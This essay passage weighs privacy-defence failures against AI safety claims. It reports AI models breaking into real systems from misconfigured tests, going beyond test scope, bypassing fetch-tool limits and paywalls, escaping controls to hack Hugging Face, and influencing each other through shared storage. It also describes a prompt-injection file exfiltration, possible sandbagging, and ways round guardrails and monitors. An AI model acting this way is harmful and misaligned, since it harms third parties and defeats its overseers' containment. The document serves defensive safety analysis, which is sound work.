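A developer can let a model attempt dangerous tasks in a test if nothing the model does can reach the outside world. The safety claim then depends on whether the model is actually isolated.

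Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a test environment was not isolated from the internet. Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, in which they had to break into simulated computers. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

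The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records, but that search missed some tests that also had internet access. It later searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, except a fourth from January 2026 that it had already identified.

The models had been told that their targets weren't real. To test whether this fully explained the attacks, Anthropic edited one record to include stronger signs that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm was more likely. However, the models never tried to do anything except solve the exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop.

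In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access while testing its hacking skills. This was the institute's normal practice at the time, and nobody claimed that the model was isolated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access in such tests by default.

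In August 2026, Anthropic added a program that watches for a model probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also reports that the company searched recent tests for isolation failures. It found no case of a model breaking out of its own *sandbox*, the software that walls off a test. Models had, however, used configuration errors, so a test could fail to be isolated even when the sandbox software worked correctly. None of these errors had led to a break-in elsewhere.

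More cases followed in October, many of them outside cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
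- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. The link-shortening cases are still informative because the fetch tool was supposed to limit what Claude could reach. Claude found a way around that limit while trying to finish its task, even though nobody was attacking the tool.

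Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This closes the route more reliably than instructing the model to respect site limits, provided nobody misconfigures the tests again. But it doesn't affect people who use Claude on the live web, and it makes it harder for Anthropic to find out in advance what the model would do there.

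### An AI that only answers questions

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act. A Scientist AI would have the intelligence, but it would have no goals of its own and could only answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

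The system would have two parts. One would generate theories $T$ that could explain the available data $D$, and the other would use them to answer questions. The probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ would be an average over the theories, weighted by how well each one is supported:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(y \mid x, T)$$

Bengio and colleagues want to use a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when the estimated risk of harm is too high. The estimate averages the risks implied by different theories, weighted by how likely each theory is. Suppose one theory has a weight of 90% and implies a 0.1% risk that a planned action will cause serious harm, and another has a weight of 10% and implies a 50% risk. The average is about 5%. A system that used only the most likely theory would class the action as safe.

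Proponents of Scientist AI argue that it is safer because training would reward it only for accurate probabilities, not for what happens after someone reads them. Today's chatbots learn partly from human approval, which can teach them to please or mislead people. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain, so it would not take a claim as true just because many people make it.

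The argument is clearest for an ideal system that calculates these probabilities exactly. A real system would be a neural network that approximates them, and nobody has shown that training such a network on difficult questions would keep it free of hidden goals. The proof behind "Privacy for Free" had a similar gap, because it assumed idealised training that differs from ordinary training.

People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to achieve some goal, carrying it out and reporting the result. The system would still only be answering questions, but the loop as a whole would pursue the goal. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that companies would have strong reasons to build agents anyway, since an agent can act faster than a system that needs a person to approve each step, and can learn more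 by choosing its own experiments. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail partly addresses this, because it would be useful even if others kept building agents.

A guardrail is a kind of filter, and Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tested by searching for inputs that the filters wrongly approved. An AI agent that proposes plans until one passes would be doing a similar search, even if it had no intention of deceiving anyone. Averaging over theories should make a Scientist AI more cautious than those filters when it is uncertain, but it would not help if all the well-supported theories shared the same mistake. A convincing test would have to give attackers full knowledge of the guardrail and let them search for harmful plans that it rates as safe.

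## How far does the privacy record carry over to AI safety?

The case for applying the lessons of privacy to AI safety is an argument by analogy:

1. Designers in both fields infer that a system is safe because its structure closes one route to harm.
2. They test it with weaker attacks than a determined opponent would use.
3. They report average results, which hide the worst cases.
4. In privacy, claims with this kind of support often failed once somebody attacked them seriously.
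5. Structural claims in AI safety with the same kind of support will therefore often fail too.

The first premise fits many AI claims, such as the belief that a hacking test was harmless because it had no internet connection. It doesn't fit every developer. Anthropic's engineers assume in *How we contain Claude across products* that any defence inside the model will sometimes fail, and they try to limit the damage when it does.

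The second premise was true of most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, but some companies now attack their own systems harder. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes using the company's strongest models to attack the barriers around its own training. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) and new paths to the internet.

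Anthropic reports that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The number of attempts alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time. Averages are more useful for predicting accidents than attacks. If an agent, unprovoked, deletes the wrong file in one task out of 10,000, a company that runs a million tasks can expect to lose about 100 files.

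The fourth premise depends on how often "often" is, and the privacy literature can't supply a number.

### The attacks nobody published

Researchers who break a defence can write a paper about it, but those who try for a month and fail usually have much less to publish. Suppose researchers attack 100 systems, break 20, and publish all 20 successes but only two of the failures. A reader who finds those 22 papers would conclude that 91% of such systems are insecure, although the attacks broke only 20%.

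Studies that attack a list of targets and report every result are less vulnerable to this problem. All five defences that Aerni and colleagues retested leaked badly, as did all six versions of PATE-GAN that Ganev and colleagues audited. But the researchers chose those targets, perhaps because they looked weak. Some failed attacks are also published, such as the gradient attacks that Valadi and colleagues couldn't get to work on modern image models. There is probably some bias in the other direction, because criminals don't publish their methods and companies can fix flaws without announcing them.

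Developers therefore can't use the record to estimate how likely a new sandbox is to fail. But the record shows that a system can pass its designers' tests and still have a serious flaw, which is enough reason to ask for better tests.

### Harms without a definition

Privacy researchers have an agreed mathematical definition of privacy loss, but nobody has an equivalent for most harms from AI. Two competent people can read the same conversation and disagree about whether a chatbot manipulated the user.

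Most of the privacy attacks didn't need the definition of privacy, though. Carlini and colleagues refuted InstaHide by recovering the private pictures. Some AI harms are just as easy to recognise, such as an agent sending a file to a stranger. The analogy is therefore strongest for hijacked agents and leaky sandboxes. It is weakest for the claim that a non-agentic AI won't work against people's interests, because nobody has settled what a successful attack on that claim would look like. This makes the claim harder to refute, but it doesn't make relying on it any safer.

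### When the system is the opponent

Unlike a gradient, an AI agent may look for a way out of whatever contains it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company's models got past the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to target it. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the models got out through the only network service they were allowed to use, and were looking for the answers to a test.

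The privacy record is too optimistic a guide to AI safety because the people who broke privacy defences were mostly small teams of researchers, whereas a model can look for a way out during every task, and its successor will probably be better at it. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with modern hacking skills. A sandbox, like a published dataset, can become unsafe without anyone changing it.

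AI safety testing also faces a problem that privacy testing did not, because a capable model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, suggest training the model on human demonstrations of the dangerous task to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand when this works.

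AI developers have one advantage over a hospital that publishes data, because they can watch a model and switch it off unless they have released the weights. The hospital can't stop people from analysing a file they have downloaded. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute describes how it paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people, then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests.

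### Structures that only raise the cost

A measure that a determined attacker can defeat may still stop everyone else. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes sandboxing as one of several layers of defence, along with alignment training, monitoring and safeguards that block misuse.

How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks will together miss only 0.25% if their errors are independent, but 5% if they miss the same attacks. An attacker who knows about both filters will look for attacks that both miss.

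In Anthropic's experience, safety layers have both helped and hindered each other. Users of its coding agent approved about 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Adding a sandbox cut requests by 84%, which should leave users more attention for the rest. But the virtual machine that isolated another Anthropic agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring what the agent was doing.

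The privacy record is a reason to state how much time, money and access an attacker would need to defeat imperfect measures, not a reason to abandon them. How much is enough depends on the harm a successful attack would cause. A company might accept a safeguard that one attacker in a thousand can defeat if the result is a leaked inbox, but not if it is a biological weapon.

### Guaranteed safe AI

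The guarantee of differential privacy covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of methods that aim for similarly strong guarantees about AI. In these methods, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* looks for a proof that the AI's proposed behaviour meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

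Suppose an AI controls the heater in a hospital's water tank. In the world model, the heater warms the water by 1 to 3 degrees a minute, and under the specification the water must never exceed 50 degrees. The water is at 40. If the AI proposes heating it for three minutes, the verifier calculates a worst case of 49 and accepts. It rejects four minutes because the worst case is 52, although the water might only have reached 44.

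*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of that paper's authors, argues that the world model doesn't have to be exact, because the guarantee holds as long as the model's range always contains the true value. A wide range makes the system overcautious but not unsafe.

Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody now has to show that the world model matches the world. If the tank is half empty, the water might warm by 5 degrees a minute and reach 55 in three minutes, even though the verifier worked correctly. The specification can fail too, since the one above would allow an AI to keep the water cool enough for dangerous bacteria to grow. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

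The reply to the critics proposes a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with what happens. After one minute, the water in the half-empty tank would be at 45 degrees, above the model's predicted maximum of 43, so the monitor would hand control to a simple backup system, which would turn off the heater. This works for harms that build up gradually, but a backup system can't retrieve an email that an agent has already sent.

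Even differential privacy depends on assumptions, and audits have caught many systems that violated them. A critic in the comments therefore went too far in replying that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Another commenter asked the harder question of how anyone could write a world model that reliably covers human psychology.

Supporters can respond by choosing narrower problems. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which would require far more biology than anyone knows. A commenter on a similar critique, Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objected that the actual proposal was to check narrower questions. For example, a machine could be proven to refuse every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens, though the proof wouldn't show that the list was complete.

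Researchers also hope that AI systems can learn world models rather than have people write them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites evidence that they can, with measurable error. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. A model could be accurate on average but wrong about a few dangerous plans, and an AI that searches for plans the verifier will accept might find those few.

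### Guarantees about information

Differential privacy avoids this difficulty because its proof is about the program and needs no model of the world. Its closest counterparts in AI safety, such as the noninterference proof for agents built on CaMeL's design, are also about the system itself. Anthropic gives the simpler example of a password that never enters a sandbox and so can't leak from it, whether the threat is the user, the model or an outside attacker.

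*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a limit on how much an untrusted AI can communicate. Suppose the AI's task is to list the prime factors of 91, smallest first. A checker can prove that 7 and 13 are correct and that no other answer is. The AI can therefore only give that answer or decline, and its choice carries at most one bit of information, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. If a task has $k$ acceptable answers, the limit is

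$$\log_2(k + 1) \text{ bits}$$

With 1,023 acceptable answers, the AI could convey up to 10 bits per task. These limits add up across tasks, as epsilons do across data releases, so over 100 such tasks it could convey up to 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text.

This guarantee is exact as long as nothing else about the reply, such as its timing, carries information. But it doesn't make the answer harmless, because the only correct answer could be a recipe for poison. It is also hard to apply to essays, business plans and most other work people want from AI, because these have vast numbers of acceptable answers.

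AI safety can have exact guarantees about particular channels, but nobody has one that covers safety as a whole. Clymer and colleagues knew of no formal property that would by itself show that an AI is trustworthy.

### Safety cases

A developer with an exact guarantee about one channel still needs to combine it with weaker evidence about the others. One way to do this is with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the method emerged after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following fixed rules didn't make developers assess their systems thoroughly.

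Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Define the AI system and the decision to deploy it.
2. Specify the outcomes that would be unacceptable.
3. Justify any assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts.
5. Assess whether any part could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess whether the parts could cause one together.

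To argue that a system is safe because it is isolated, a developer has to show that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and that it can't cause an unacceptable outcome through them. Architectural safety claims usually leave out the second point. The system's structure can support the first, while a *red team*, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf, can test both. The developer also has to argue that the red team is roughly as good at finding attacks as real opponents would be.

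Developers need to renew some safety arguments regularly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. That argument may not apply to the developer's next model.

Critics say that safety cases can create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Clymer and colleagues cite an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry's author proposed "risk cases" that would focus reviewers on how a system could fail. Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a risk case for each AI system, and regulators to withdraw approval if new evidence invalidates the safety case.

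In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) points out that safety engineers usually focus on harm from intended use, not from deliberate attacks. The privacy record has the most to add on deliberate attacks, because designers in that field also tended to underestimate their attackers.

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese news story by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a second team member to write a dissenting report on each case. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and the company must be ready to pause training if a new flaw could invalidate the case. The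 dissenting report resembles a risk case, except that its author works for the developer.

### Rewriting "this agent is safe because it is sandboxed"

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, shows what this claim leaves out. The original version ran in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user had shared and contact only approved internet addresses. One of these addresses belonged to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to run.

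Someone outside the company reported an attack that used this address. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on its approved list. Anthropic's engineers wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

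The designers had thought of the list of allowed addresses as a set of safe destinations, but allowing an address also let the agent use every function available there. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, also distinguishes between what an agent can reach and what it may do there. Anthropic fixed the problem with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own access token.

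A developer of a similar agent could replace "this agent is safe because it is sandboxed" with a narrower claim:

| Part | What the developer states |
|---|---|
| System | A named version of the agent and its model, in a specified virtual machine, with a published list of approved addresses and no storage shared with other agents |
| Threat model | An outsider who knows the design, can put any text in the user's folder and can practise on a copy; a user whom an outsider has tricked; or the model itself, looking for a shortcut |
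| Scope | The user's passwords don't leave the computer, and files in the folder go only to the user's account. The claim doesn't cover damage to those files, false summaries or services that the user connects later |
| Structural evidence | The passwords never enter the virtual machine, and a filter blocks requests that don't carry the right token |
| Attack evidence | A red team with full knowledge of the design tried to misuse every function at every approved address and to break out of the virtual machine. The developer reports the number of attempts and the worst result for each route |
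| Refuting finding | A planted fake password or marked file turns up anywhere outside its permitted location, or the agent contacts an unapproved address. The developer then suspends the agent |

The claim is limited to a named model because a more capable one might break out of the same virtual machine. It rules out shared storage because agents in separate sandboxes could use it to influence each other. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), recounts that OpenAI's agents did this by leaving each other instructions in a shared store of software packages, and that those instructions changed what the recipients did. Testing each sandbox separately could miss this influence.

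The threat model includes the tricked user because of an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher persuaded an employee to give Anthropic's coding agent, Claude, a prompt that looked routine but told it to send cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The instructions came from the user, so little marked them as malicious. Anthropic concluded that only barriers outside the model, such as keeping the passwords out of its reach, would reliably stop such an attack.

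The structural argument about passwords assumes that the agent can't break out of the virtual machine, while the attack evidence is limited by the number of attempts. If a red team fails in all 300 independent attempts, it can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attackers may also be better than the red team.

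The fake password works like a canary in a privacy audit. It has no legitimate use, so if it turns up outside the computer even once, the claim is false, whether or not the model intended harm. If it never turns up, the developer has learned less, because an attacker might have taken only unmarked files.
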